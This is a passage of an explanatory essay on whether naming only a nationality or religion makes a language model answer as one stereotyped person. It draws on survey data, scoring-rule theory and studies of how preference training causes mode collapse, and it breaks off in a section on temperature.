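# Does naming only a nationality or religion force a language model to answer as one stereotyped person?

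## The argument that a bare cultural label can only produce a stereotype

Users can steer a large language model by telling it who is supposed to be speaking. One common way is a label-only prompt, which gives just a nationality or religion, as in "answer as a Japanese person" or "answer as a Muslim," and leaves out details such as age, town, schooling and politics. Researchers have compared the model's answers with those that real members of these groups give in surveys, and have often complained that the model's answers are stereotyped. One explanation is that a bare label carries too little information to produce anything but a stereotype.

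*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) includes an early example of what this argument objects to. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues gave a model built by the AI company Anthropic a question from a cross-national opinion survey, which asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable, or not a moral issue. With no country in the prompt, the model gave "depends on the situation" a probability of 67.3 percent and "morally unacceptable" 0.8 percent. When the prompt asked how "someone from Russia" would answer, "morally unacceptable" rose to 73.9 percent, and "morally acceptable" was at 0.5 percent.

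Among actual Russians, about 31 percent had chosen "unacceptable" and 42.1 percent "acceptable". The model had all but ruled out "acceptable", the most common answer among Russians. Americans chose "unacceptable" about as often as Russians did, so there was hardly a national difference on that option, but the model's written reply still described one. It cited conservative views on sexuality, traditional family values and Orthodox Christian morality, and concluded with a claim about "most Russians", although the question had been about one person.

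### Wordings and purposes

Researchers word these requests in similar ways, but the wordings literally ask for different things. "Someone from Russia" could be any Russian. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, told a series of OpenAI models to respond as "an average human being born in" a given country and living there. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, used "You are an average person from Japan answering a survey question." Hardly anyone is average on every question, so a literal reader would take both as requests for the middle of the population. Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, put "You are a citizen of" and the country's name before the question, which specifies only a legal fact. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026),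 in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, asked for values and norms "widely shared" in a culture, "avoiding stereotypes", which requests a consensus but adds no further fact about the speaker.

Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, tried more than a dozen prompt templates, some with room for a list of personal traits. One template refers to a "typical survey respondent" and another to "dominant cultural norms". One instructs the model to prefer moderate answers when in doubt, while another instructs it to be decisive, since people rarely choose the exact middle of a scale. Another requests the views that set the speaker apart from someone in another country, which comes close to requesting a caricature. Even so, Abels and colleagues found that the choice of wording had only a modest effect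 on performance. These templates all name countries, but a prompt that names only a religion gives the model just as little description of the speaker.

Whether an answer is bad depends on the purpose of the prompt. Durmus and colleagues used the country prompt to bring out a model's assumptions about people from different places, so for them the Russian answer is evidence of those assumptions. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, describes silicon sampling, in which a model plays survey respondents, as a proposed cheaper and faster substitute for real respondents as survey costs rise and response rates fall. For that purpose, the Russian answer is wrong by about 43 percentage points. Tao and colleagues had in mind users who need English for work but may still prefer to convey their own values in it, and who can easily shift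 the text by naming their country. Such a user may care little about the national range of opinion but needs an answer that suits them personally, and the model has only their country to go on.

### From prompt to answer

A survey respondent gives one answer, but the percentages above are probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible answer. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. For a multiple-choice question, the relevant pieces are the option letters, and researchers with the right access can read the probability of each, as Durmus and colleagues did. An ordinary user sees only the reply. To produce it, the software draws one piece at random, in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the reply is complete.

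A setting called temperature alters the draw. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. Higher values shrink the differences between options, lower values widen them, and at 0 the most probable option is always chosen. In the Russian example, "unacceptable" was about 148 times as probable as "acceptable". That ratio would fall to about 12 at a temperature of 2 and grow to nearly 22,000 at 0.5. Because the operation preserves the order of the options, no temperature could have made "acceptable" the more frequent of the two, as it is among Russians. Abels and colleagues also point out that on an ordered scale, a high temperature tends to pull the average answer toward the middle, so the added variety can make the average less accurate.

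Researchers choose very different temperature settings. Luther and Brown used the maximum and collected 50 runs per country, hoping to get the variety of a human population, while Eren and colleagues used 0. At 0, a model gives the same answer each time it gets the same prompt, however much it has learned about the range of opinion, so uniform answers at that setting are not evidence about the label's effect.

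The probabilities result from two stages of training. Developers first train a base model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. They then turn it into an assistant through further training, known as post-training. In one widespread method, people compare or rate replies, and the training makes the preferred kind more probable. Anthropic's model was trained this way, with mostly North American raters, and also through a second procedure based on a short list of written principles. For opinion questions, a model is calibrated if its probabilities match the shares of people who give each answer. Durmus and colleagues remark that models with this sort of feedback training tend to be less well calibrated than base models and to spread probability less evenly over the options.

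### The argument in four steps

With these pieces in place, the case for inevitability runs as follows.

1. A nationality or religion fixes no single answer. Members of the group disagree, and the prompt does not identify which of them is speaking.
2. With nothing else to go on, the model must return one typical voice.
3. A typical voice for a whole people is a caricature.
4. A label-only prompt therefore inevitably produces a caricature.

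This is a reconstruction. None of the works discussed here defends the whole chain, and none of them asserts step 4.

Step 1 is the safest. The prompt is compatible with many answers and selects none, which philosophers would call underdetermination. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that each country they name contains diverse viewpoints. Yao and colleagues measured such diversity by giving a standard values questionnaire to people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The average distance between demographic groups within a culture was 0.306, compared with 0.354 between cultures. These figures suggest that knowing someone's culture leaves much about their values unknown.

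Wang comes closest to asserting step 2, with its representative respondent, a single imagined person who stands for everybody. Wang's hypothesis was that the country's name works as an assumption, "a single expectation attached to the country name". If so, adding the name should bring the simulated country averages much closer to the real ones, and other facts about a respondent should add little. The rival hypothesis was that the name calls up calibrated knowledge that further detail can refine, in which case each added fact should bring the averages closer. The results favoured the single expectation, in two small models from Alibaba and Meta. Wang reports what these two models do and does not make step 2's much stronger claim that a model must do it.

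The voice may also not be typical of the culture. Yao and colleagues found that simulated members of a culture tended to resemble adults under 45 more closely than older ones, and they conclude that a generic cultural persona involves "an implicit representational choice".

The vocabulary of step 3 is easier to find in the literature than its inference. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) reports a growing concern that simulated people are "flattened caricatures". *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) also uses the word "caricature", for simulated populations in which a person's group determines their opinions far more than it does in real life. Neither paper infers the caricature from the voice being typical. A caricature exaggerates what sets a group apart, which a typical answer need not do. The Russian answer did exaggerate, but it was not the typical answer. *LLM-as-a-Demographic*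 (2026) makes the more cautious claim that a persona *may* activate the stereotypes a model associates with a group instead of the group's own perspective.

Cheng and colleagues also give a reason to doubt step 4. In their tests of GPT-4, which went beyond national groups, some simulations were much more prone to caricature than others. Those of political and marginalized groups were especially prone to it, as were those on general, uncontroversial topics. Someone who thinks caricature is inevitable could reply that every simulation contains at least a little, but they would still need something other than the thinness of the label to explain why the amount varies.

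### Three diagnoses

One possible cause of stereotyped answers is a defect in the model. Durmus and colleagues suggest that their model may have had little training data specific to Russia and so learned only superficial associations between the country and certain values. They propose more multilingual text, more varied raters and more inclusive written principles. The other possible cause is post-training. Durmus and colleagues found that the amount of feedback training had no strong effect on whose opinions the output resembled, but this does not settle whether the training narrows the range of answers.

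A second explanation is that the prompt describes the speaker in too little detail, or asks for an "average person", which the model then supplies. Eren and colleagues offer some support for this. They used software to search for better instructions, and the best version beat the handwritten prompt on four of five models. However, their score is the distance between a country's average position and the model's position on a two-dimensional map of values, so a prompt could score perfectly even if the model gave the same answers every time.

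The remaining diagnosis is that the task is unclear. Someone who writes "answer as a Russian" may want one plausible individual, the most common answer, the accepted norm or the whole range of opinion, and often has not decided which. Yao and colleagues asked their participants separately what they valued and what they thought their community expected. In nearly all the cultures examined, the simulated profiles were closer to the perceived expectations than to the personal values, so the same output was less wrong as an answer about expectations than as one about personal values.

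Changing one thing at a time can distinguish the diagnoses. The last row of the table concerns a distribution request, which is a prompt for the share of the group that would give each answer.

| What changes | If the model is at fault | If the prompt is at fault | If the task is confused |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, with the same prompt | Caricature grows or shrinks with the training | Little improvement, since the description is as thin as before | Models may settle on different readings, none of them clearly right |
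| The wording or the facts about the speaker | Little improvement, since missing knowledge stays missing | Large improvement | Improvement only where the new words settle which answer the user wants |
| The requested output: shares in place of one person's answer | The shares come out wrong too | Little improvement, since the label is still bare | Large improvement for users who wanted the range |

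The first column combines two possible causes, the training text and post-training. If the training text causes the error, a base model and the assistant made from it should both misrepresent Russians. If post-training causes it, the base model should match the real shares more closely on the same prompt, and the assistant might still state those shares correctly when asked.

The four-step argument makes two predictions. Adding facts about the speaker should reduce stereotyping, because those facts supply what the label left out. Switching to a different model should not, because the prompt would still lack the same information. The second prediction is vulnerable to a single counterexample, since the argument claims that caricature is inevitable. A model would refute the argument if it received only the word "Russian" and its answers, over many draws, roughly matched the proportions found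 among Russians.

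## What a label leaves open, and why that alone does not force a single answer

Step 2 of the argument says that a model with only a label to go on must return one typical voice. But we can reason about a person from few facts without imagining a typical one, by assigning a probability to each possible answer. P(answer | country) is the probability of an answer given the speaker's country, where the vertical bar means "given" and the condition comes after it. "Japanese" is one such condition. It leaves the speaker's answer open, but the probabilities can still be definite, much as the odds of a die are definite before anyone throws it.

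Suppose that 55 percent of a country's people answer A to some survey question, 30 percent answer B and 15 percent answer C. A calibrated model given only the speaker's country assigns the three answers probabilities of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15. A hundred draws from it give roughly 55 As, 30 Bs and 15 Cs, though the number of As typically varies by about five either way. A model that always picks the most likely answer gives 100 As. Both models received the same label, so the label cannot explain the difference.

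The missing facts about the speaker do not change this. Say that half of the country's adults are under 45 and divide 70/20/10 over the three answers, while the older half divide 40/40/20. If the prompt doesn't mention age, the right response is to average the two groups, which gives 55/30/15 again. In general,

P(answer | country) = Σ P(profile | country) × P(answer | profile, country),

where a profile is any combination of age, schooling, politics and so on, and the sum runs over all the profiles in the country. Nothing in the formula requires a decision about whether the speaker is young or old. It does require knowledge of how common each profile is and how its members answer, and a real model may have learned either of these badly. That would be a gap in the model's knowledge of the country, which is a different problem from a short prompt.

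A religious label also leaves facts open, including the person's country. An answer for "Muslim" should average over Indonesians, Egyptians, French Muslims and many others, weighted by their numbers.

### How much people in one country disagree

The gap between 55/30/15 and 100/0/0 matters because people from the same country often disagree. In *Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity* (2015), Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg used the World Values Survey and its European sister survey to calculate how often two randomly chosen people from the same country give different answers to a randomly chosen question. The average over 76 countries was 52.9 percent, with a low of 42.7 percent in Jordan and a high of 60.2 percent in Zambia. In the 55/30/15 country, two people differ with probability 1 − (0.55² + 0.30² + 0.15²), or 58.5 percent, which is above the average but within the range of real countries.

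Desmet and colleagues also measured how much of the world's variation in answers lies between countries. They used the fixation index, a measure from population genetics that gives the variance between groups as a share of the total variance. It was 7.4 percent for countries, so more than 92 percent of the variation was within countries. For ethnic groups within a country, the index averaged only 1.2 percent.

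Psychologists who study values have found much the same. In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) analysed data from students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples from 19 European countries, and World Values Survey samples from 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most, and concluded that this refutes strong claims that culture determines values. Only conformity values looked like good candidates for values that members of a culture share with each other but not with outsiders. According to Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, Fischer and Schwartz's work shows that country explains on average only 2 to 12 percent of the variation in individuals' values.

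A country label can explain a small share of the variance in individual answers even when opinion differs greatly between countries. If 64 percent of people answer yes to a yes-or-no question in one country and 36 percent do in another of equal size, the majorities are on opposite sides, but only about 8 percent of the variance lies between the countries. Knowing the country would raise someone's accuracy in guessing individual answers from 50 to 64 percent, which is useful but still leaves more than a third of the guesses wrong.

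Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021), in *On “Nationology”*, argue that individual figures are the wrong way to measure culture because culture is by definition collective. They would first average out the "random noise and arbitrary variation" among individuals. When they averaged World Values Survey responses within towns and regions, nations accounted for most of the remaining variation, and religious, ethnic and linguistic groups added very little.

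This is compatible with the 7.4 percent. Suppose each town were a random group of 100 compatriots. Averaging their answers would cut the within-country variance to a hundredth, and the between-country share would rise from 7.4 to about 89 percent. So knowing the country helps a great deal in predicting a group's average answers but rather little in predicting one person's. A model meant to stand in for survey respondents also has to reproduce the variation that Akaliyski and colleagues average away.

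Other facts about a person fill in some of what their country leaves open. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared the answers of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel with those of ten commercial language models that were not assigned a nationality. Some people's answers matched the models' more closely than others', and country alone explained about as much of this variation as 15 social and demographic variables together. Combining country with those variables explained substantially more than either did alone. Closeness to the models is not the same as variation in people's values, but the results suggest that country and the other variables each provide information that the other does not.

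### The best single answer depends on the scoring

Even someone who knows the 55/30/15 split exactly has to choose what to say when asked for one answer, and the choice depends on how the asker will count errors. Suppose A, B and C are points 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from "agree" to "disagree". The table compares four possible replies with the answer of a randomly chosen person from the country.

| Reply | Chance of an exact match | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
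|---|---|---|---|
| A (1) | 55% | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| B (2) | 30% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| C (3) | 15% | 1.40 | 2.50 |
| 1.6 | 0% | 0.66 | 0.54 |

If only exact matches count, the best reply is the mode, the most common answer, which is A. If the penalty is the distance from the person's answer, the best reply is the median, the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. That is also A, because more than half the country chose it. With shares of 45, 40 and 15, the mode would still be A but the median would be B. If the penalty is the square of the distance, the best reply is the mean, 1.6, which nobody in the country answered. A respondent who has to tick one of the three boxes should then tick B, the closest option, although 70 percent of the country did not.

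"The typical answer" is ambiguous even for an expert with perfect data. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) describes the same problem in economics and meteorology, where people often ask forecasters for a "best prediction" without defining "best". Some forecasters then report a mean, others a median or a mode.

Gneiting uses a simulated asset whose value fluctuates daily to show that the best forecaster can depend on the error measure. The statistician knows the process that generates the values and always predicts the true mean, while the pessimist predicts 0.05 every day and the optimist predicts 5. Under squared error the statistician wins, with 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. Under absolute error the pessimist narrowly beats the statistician, 0.96 to 0.97. Under relative error, which divides the miss by the forecast, the optimist does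 best. Gneiting recommends either telling forecasters the error measure in advance or asking them for a specific quantity, such as the mean, and the prompt "Answer as a Japanese person" does neither.

Scores that compare answers one at a time can also favour a model with no variety. A model that always answers A matches a random member of the 55/30/15 country 55 percent of the time. A calibrated model that draws its answers matches only 41.5 percent of the time, because it sometimes gives B when the person answered A. The score used by Wightman and colleagues has the same problem. They divide the distance between a person's answer and the model's by the number of options, then subtract the result from one. On the three-point scale, always answering A scores 0.80 on average and calibrated draws score 0.75. Their main analysis avoids that penalty by asking each question 20 times and keeping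 the majority answer. Both models would then usually end up with the same A and the same score, so the analysis cannot reward a model for having the right spread, which was not its purpose.

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tests whether naming a country moves four recent models' answers closer to the full distribution of World Values Survey responses from that country. By that standard, a model that always gives the same answer does badly.

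### What cross-entropy training rewards

The choice of score also matters in training, because developers adjust a model to improve its score. The usual score for base models is cross-entropy, which they learn by minimising. At each point in the training text, this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* that losses of this kind "reward models for producing the more likely text outputs" and so discourage a wide range of acceptable answers. If they are right, something close to step 2 holds for every model trained in the standard way.

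The theory of scoring rules allows a direct test. A scoring rule gives a forecaster a reward that depends on the probabilities they state and on what then happens. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster who believes a distribution *Q* can never expect a higher reward from stating a different one. The rule is strictly proper if stating anything other than *Q* lowers the expected reward. Forecasting sites use such rules. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), Metaculus scores its users with the logarithmic rule, and Good Judgement Open uses the Brier score.

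The logarithmic rule scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. Cross-entropy is the same quantity with the sign reversed, so low cross-entropy means a high logarithmic score. The next table shows how four forecasts would score in the 55/30/15 country. The first column of results is a loss, where lower is better, and the other two are rewards, where higher is better.

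| Stated probabilities for A, B, C | Cross-entropy (lower is better) | Linear score | Zero-one score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 / 30 / 15 | 0.97 | 0.415 | 0.55 |
| One third each | 1.10 | 0.333 | 0.33 |
| 90 / 8 / 2 | 1.40 | 0.522 | 0.55 |
| 100 / 0 / 0 | infinite | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Cross-entropy is lowest when the forecast matches the true shares. A forecast of 90/8/2 leans so heavily on the majority that it does worse than giving each answer a third, as someone who knows nothing about the country would. Putting all the probability on A makes cross-entropy infinite, because some people answer B and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

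Suppose the model has drifted to probabilities of 70/15/15 for answers A, B and C, while A appears in 55 percent of the texts and B in 30 percent. Moving a tiny amount of probability, δ, from A to B raises the average loss by 0.55δ/0.70, or about 0.79δ, through the texts with answer A, and lowers it by 0.30δ/0.15, or 2δ, through the texts with answer B. The total loss falls, so training moves probability back toward B, the less common answer. This continues until the ratio of true share to model probability is the same for every answer. Since the shares and the probabilities each add up to one, they must then be equal. Cross-entropy does give common answers more probability than rare ones, but only in proportion to how common they are.

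The excess loss from stating *p* when the truth is *q* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ *q* log(*q*/*p*). It is zero when *p* and *q* are equal and positive otherwise. For 90/8/2 it is 0.43, the difference between 1.40 and 0.97.

Other scoring rules would have the effect Wang and colleagues describe. The linear score uses the stated probability without the logarithm, so a forecast of 100/0/0 scores highest on average. Gneiting and Raftery warn that despite its intuitive appeal, this score is not proper and encourages forecasters to overstate the most likely outcomes. The zero-one score gives credit only when the forecaster's top answer comes true. It is proper but not strictly proper, since any forecast with A on top scores 0.55 on average, and training on it would not push a model to learn the shares of B and C. Developers use neither score to train base models.

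A real model may not reach the mathematical optimum. Gneiting and Raftery point out that maximum likelihood, the statistical method behind cross-entropy training, is a special case of fitting by a strictly proper score, and that the estimates from such fits approach the true values as data accumulate. This reasoning assumes that some setting of the model's parameters is correct and that the fitting finds it. A network with limited capacity, trained on few texts from a small country, may end up far from the optimum.

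A model too crude to distinguish the two age groups, whose answers divide 70/20/10 and 40/40/20, would minimise its loss by predicting 55/30/15 for both. It would miss the difference between young and old but still give all three answers. Wang and colleagues worry about this kind of error, for instance that a model will miss how Black women and White women differ within the group "women". Limited capacity could well cause that, but it doesn't explain why the answers about women in general would bunch together. Wang and colleagues did find such bunching when they compared model replies with those of human participants, but they used the default temperature of 1, so the temperature did not cause it. The narrowness they observed therefore needs a cause beyond cross-entropy.

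### Texts about a group and texts by its members

Wang and colleagues can answer this objection well, mostly from their own paper. Strict propriety concerns whatever distribution the data come from. A language model's data are texts, which seldom state who wrote them. A Japanese person who complains online about the trains doesn't usually start by saying they're Japanese. When a text does mention a nationality or another identity, the author may well be an outsider describing the group.

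The user wants P(answer | the speaker is Japanese). Training can most directly supply something closer to P(answer | the text mentions a Japanese person), which may be very different. Suppose that half of the passages that name Japan and attach an opinion to it come from Japanese people, who split 55/30/15 among answers A, B and C. The other half come from foreigners, who attribute A to Japan 95 percent of the time, B 4 percent and C 1 percent. Cross-entropy is then lowest when the model predicts the average of the two groups, 75/17/8. A model that learned those numbers would have done its training task perfectly, but its answers would be less varied than real Japanese opinion and shifted toward the foreigners' idea of it.

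Wang and colleagues use the point about authorship to explain why models sometimes sound more like outsiders imitating a group than like its members. They explain flattening separately, but the point about authorship explains it better than their own account does. Their results also give it some support. Prompts using first and last names such as "Darnell Pierre" often brought replies closer to what Black participants wrote than prompts using the label "Black man" did, though not in every case. A name often accompanies a person's own writing, so this is what one would expect if the label had led models to draw on the wrong texts.

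The reply is limited because writing about a group isn't necessarily more uniform than the group. Foreign commentators might disagree among themselves, and newspapers might quote dissidents far out of proportion to their numbers. The model's answers would then be more varied than the group's. Finding out whether the texts are too narrow requires checking each group and topic, since the length of the prompt doesn't show it.

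Wang and colleagues also limit their claim to current training methods. They expect the limitations to last as long as developers train on online text in its current form with likelihood losses. They make no claim about other methods, such as pretraining with human feedback or on a new dataset that links texts to their authors' identities. The problem therefore comes from a training method that developers could change, which leaves open whether a label-only prompt would have the same result in a model trained differently.

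The researchers suggest that OpenAI's alignment training is another cause of the especially narrow answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This training is part of post-training, where the objective need not be a strictly proper score. They also included a model called Wizard Vicuna Uncensored to show that the problems arise without alignment, and its answers were narrower than people's too. That is evidence against blaming alignment for everything, but this model is not a base model. Its makers had trained it further on machine-generated replies, after removing those that moralised. If the remaining replies were already alike, cross-entropy would have taught the model to copy their sameness. A comparison with a true base model would test the original claim more cleanly.

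### What one reply cannot show

When a label leaves the answer open, a reply that gives only one option cannot show how the group divides. Someone who asks once and gets A learns nothing from it about the 45 percent who would have said something else. A Japanese colleague who answers A has not shown the range of Japanese opinion either, but that does not make the colleague a caricature.

The limitation comes from asking for one answer, and it becomes serious when many people rely on the same model. If a thousand users each ask a model that always answers A, each gets the country's most common answer, which is hard to fault. But the thousand replies together include no B or C, whereas a calibrated model would have given about 300 Bs and 150 Cs.

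A user cannot tell from a single reply which kind of model produced it, but can by asking the same question repeatedly in fresh conversations. For the 55/30/15 country, a calibrated model would answer A five times in a row about 5 percent of the time, and ten times in a row about once in 400 attempts.

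## Why assistant models return the same answer every time

In the simplest test of this kind, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI assistant model from 2024, to give one answer, choosing A with a probability of 0.7 and B with a probability of 0.3. They sent the prompt 200 times at a temperature of 1 and got 200 As. When they swapped the two probabilities, they got 200 Bs. The probabilities in the prompt affected only which answer the model gave every time.

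Prompts for other distributions failed in the same way. A prompt for half 1s and half 5s, with nothing in between, produced two hundred 1s. A prompt for a 50/30/20 split among three options produced the first option 98 percent of the time. This is mode collapse, in which repeated calls return the same answer when they should return several.

According to step 2 of the argument, a model given only a label must answer in one typical voice. A prompt that says only "Japanese" leaves the model to work out the share of each answer. The 70/30 prompt stated the shares, and GPT-4o still gave one answer. A lack of information therefore cannot be the general reason why assistant models repeat themselves.

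The model only has to give A a probability of 0.7 to pass this test, because the sampling software makes the random draw.

Written instructions for making the draw did not help either. In one version, GPT-4o had to write down a random number between 0 and 1, then answer A if it was below 0.7 and B otherwise. It followed the rule, but in 200 attempts its numbers were all between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A. When asked only for a random number between 1 and 100, it gave 42 in 78 percent of calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52 percent of calls.

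### The same test on survey questions

Jang and colleagues then took 100 questions with five-point scales from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. They gave GPT-4o personas, which were short descriptions of a respondent's race, sex, age, education, income and party. To measure repetition, they paired 20 of the questions with five personas each and queried the model 50 times for each of the 100 pairs. All 50 answers were the same in 57 pairs, and one answer came up more than 90 percent of the time in 80 pairs.

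Some repetition is appropriate here, since people who share six traits presumably disagree less than the whole country does. But if the model had put 5 percent of its probability on other answers, it would give 50 identical replies only about 8 percent of the time. In most of these pairs, it must have put close to 100 percent on one option. These prompts also described people in much more detail than a label-only prompt does.

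Other assistant models collapse to one answer to different degrees. On the 70/30 target, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer in every call, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave its more frequent answer 77 percent of the time, close to the intended 70. GPT-5.4 did worse when it had to choose evenly among the numbers 1 to 5, giving one of them 46 percent of the time instead of 20.

Jang and colleagues compare a model's answers with the target using total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. This equals the fraction of answers that would have to change to match the target, so a model that answers A all 200 times when the target is 70% A scores 0.30. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three other assistant models on five targets each, and 21 of the 25 distances were above 0.20.

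### Base models and the assistants made from them

If post-training causes the collapse, base models should do better on the same targets. Jang and colleagues compared three base models with the assistants their developers made from them. The table gives the average distance from five stated distributions.

| Model family | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | 0.19 | 0.34 |
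| Mistral-7B-v0.3 (Mistral) | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 0.20 | 0.54 |

On average, post-training made the error between about 1.8 and 2.7 times as large. The base models also had large errors, and each missed both of the five-option targets by more than 0.20. In some cases the assistant did better. Meta's assistant matched the 70/30 target to within 0.02, while its base model was off by 0.15.

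Another model, OLMo-2, has a public copy from the end of each training stage, so researchers can follow the change step by step. The base model's average distance was 0.236. It rose to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies. It reached 0.411 after direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected replies, and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Each stage starts from the result of the one before, so these figures do not show what any stage would do alone.

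Extra training alone does not cause collapse. Alibaba also made a coding model by training the Qwen2.5 base on trillions more pieces of text, which were not instructions and replies. Its average distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's.

One weakness of the comparison is that the base models saw three worked examples before each question, because they do not reliably follow bare instructions, while the assistants saw none. Jang and colleagues addressed this by keeping the prompt fixed and changing only the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They subtracted the base weights from the assistant's, multiplied the difference by a factor, and added the result to the base weights. For Qwen2.5, the distance rose from 0.198 at a factor of 0 (the base model) to 0.459 at 1 (the released assistant) and 0.519 at 1.25. The distance also rose steadily for OLMo-2 when they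 scaled the change from its supervised stage.

The models in these matched pairs are all small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Large assistants such as GPT-4o also collapse, but Jang and colleagues had no base versions of them to test, so attributing their collapse to post-training is an extrapolation.

Asking a model to state probabilities is also an artificial task. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked models how "someone from" a given country would answer World Values Survey questions. They compared the models' probabilities for each answer with the real share of people who gave it, using a similarity score where 1 is a perfect match. Meta's Llama-3-8B base model scored 0.765 on average, and the assistant version scored 0.613.

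When Cao and colleagues replaced the country in the prompt with a random one, the base model's score barely changed, at 0.764. Its probabilities resembled human answers in general, whichever country the prompt named, so it did not outscore the assistant by making better use of the label. The assistant's score fell slightly more, from 0.613 to 0.599. In this pair, post-training seems to have damaged the spread of answers without making the model much more sensitive to the country.

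### How preference training sharpens probabilities

Base models are trained with cross-entropy, which is lowest when their probabilities match the true shares. Preference training instead raises the average reward, where each reply's reward is a number that reflects how much raters like it. If a model gives reply *y* the probability *p*(*y*) and the reward is *r*(*y*), the average is Σ *p*(*y*)*r*(*y*). This has the same flaw as the linear score, because a model maximises it by giving all the probability to the reply with the highest reward, however small its lead.

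Developers usually restrain this with a penalty for moving away from the base model. The objective becomes

Σ *p*(*y*)*r*(*y*) − β Σ *p*(*y*) log(*p*(*y*)/*p*₀(*y*)),

where *p*₀ stands for the base model's probabilities and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Setting the derivative to zero for each reply, while keeping the total probability at one, gives log(*p*(*y*)/*p*₀(*y*)) = *r*(*y*)/β plus a constant. The best probabilities are therefore

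*p*(*y*) ∝ *p*₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β),

where ∝ means "proportional to". If three survey answers earn equal rewards, the exponential is the same for all of them and cancels out, so the base model's shares survive. Small differences in reward can matter a great deal, however. With β at 0.1, an advantage of 0.2 for one answer multiplies its odds by about 7.

Even when several replies are equally good, raters may favour the one that sounds most familiar. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias and propose it as a major cause of mode collapse. They draw on psychological research finding that people tend to like what they have encountered before and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

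The derivation in *Verbalized Sampling* measures familiarity by the base model's own log probability, since a base model gives high probability to conventional text. The reward is then

*r*(*y*) = *r*ₜ(*y*) + α log *p*₀(*y*),

where *r*ₜ is the reply's true usefulness and α is the weight of the raters' taste for the familiar. The full formula includes a noise term, but it is the same for every reply to a given prompt and cancels. Putting this reward into the solution above gives

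*p*(*y*) ∝ *p*₀(*y*) × *p*₀(*y*)^(α/β) × exp(*r*ₜ(*y*)/β) = *p*₀(*y*)^γ × exp(*r*ₜ(*y*)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Whenever α is positive, γ is greater than 1. For answers of equal true usefulness, the tuned distribution is the base distribution raised to the power γ and rescaled. For example, if γ is 3, cubing shares of 55%, 30% and 15% gives 0.166, 0.027 and 0.003, which rescale to about 85%, 14% and 2%.

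To test whether α is positive, Zhang and colleagues used a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of replies that answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters still found the more conventional reply more helpful, and the estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model used to measure conventionality.

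The amount of sharpening depends on β. With α at 0.57, a β of 0.285 gives a power of 3. A β of 0.1 gives a power of 6.7, which turns 55/30/15 into roughly 98/2/0. These conversions are rough because the estimates come from average log probabilities over whole written replies, while a survey answer may be a single letter.

Typicality bias cannot be the only cause. According to Jang and colleagues, Mistral's public description of its assistant mentions supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning from human feedback, and OLMo-2 had already become worse before its preference training began. Supervised fine-tuning normally uses cross-entropy, which trains a model to match its example replies, so those replies are the likely cause. If they give each kind of question one polished answer, a model that fits them perfectly will do the same.

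This account explains why an assistant keeps giving one answer, but it explains less well which answer it gives. Sharpening raises probabilities to a power, which preserves their order, so it cannot by itself make a minority view the most likely answer. Anthropic's model gave "unacceptable" a much higher probability than "acceptable" for Russians, who lean towards "acceptable". Either the base model already ranked the answers wrongly, or the rewards favoured one of them.

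But sharpening can magnify an existing error. Foreigners' writing about Japan might shift a base model's probabilities from 55/30/15 to 75/17/8, and sharpening with a power of 3 would then make them about 99/1/0.

### Why temperature does not repair it

If post-training only raised the base model's probabilities to the power γ, sampling at temperature γ would exactly undo it, because a temperature of *T* raises probabilities to the power 1/*T*.

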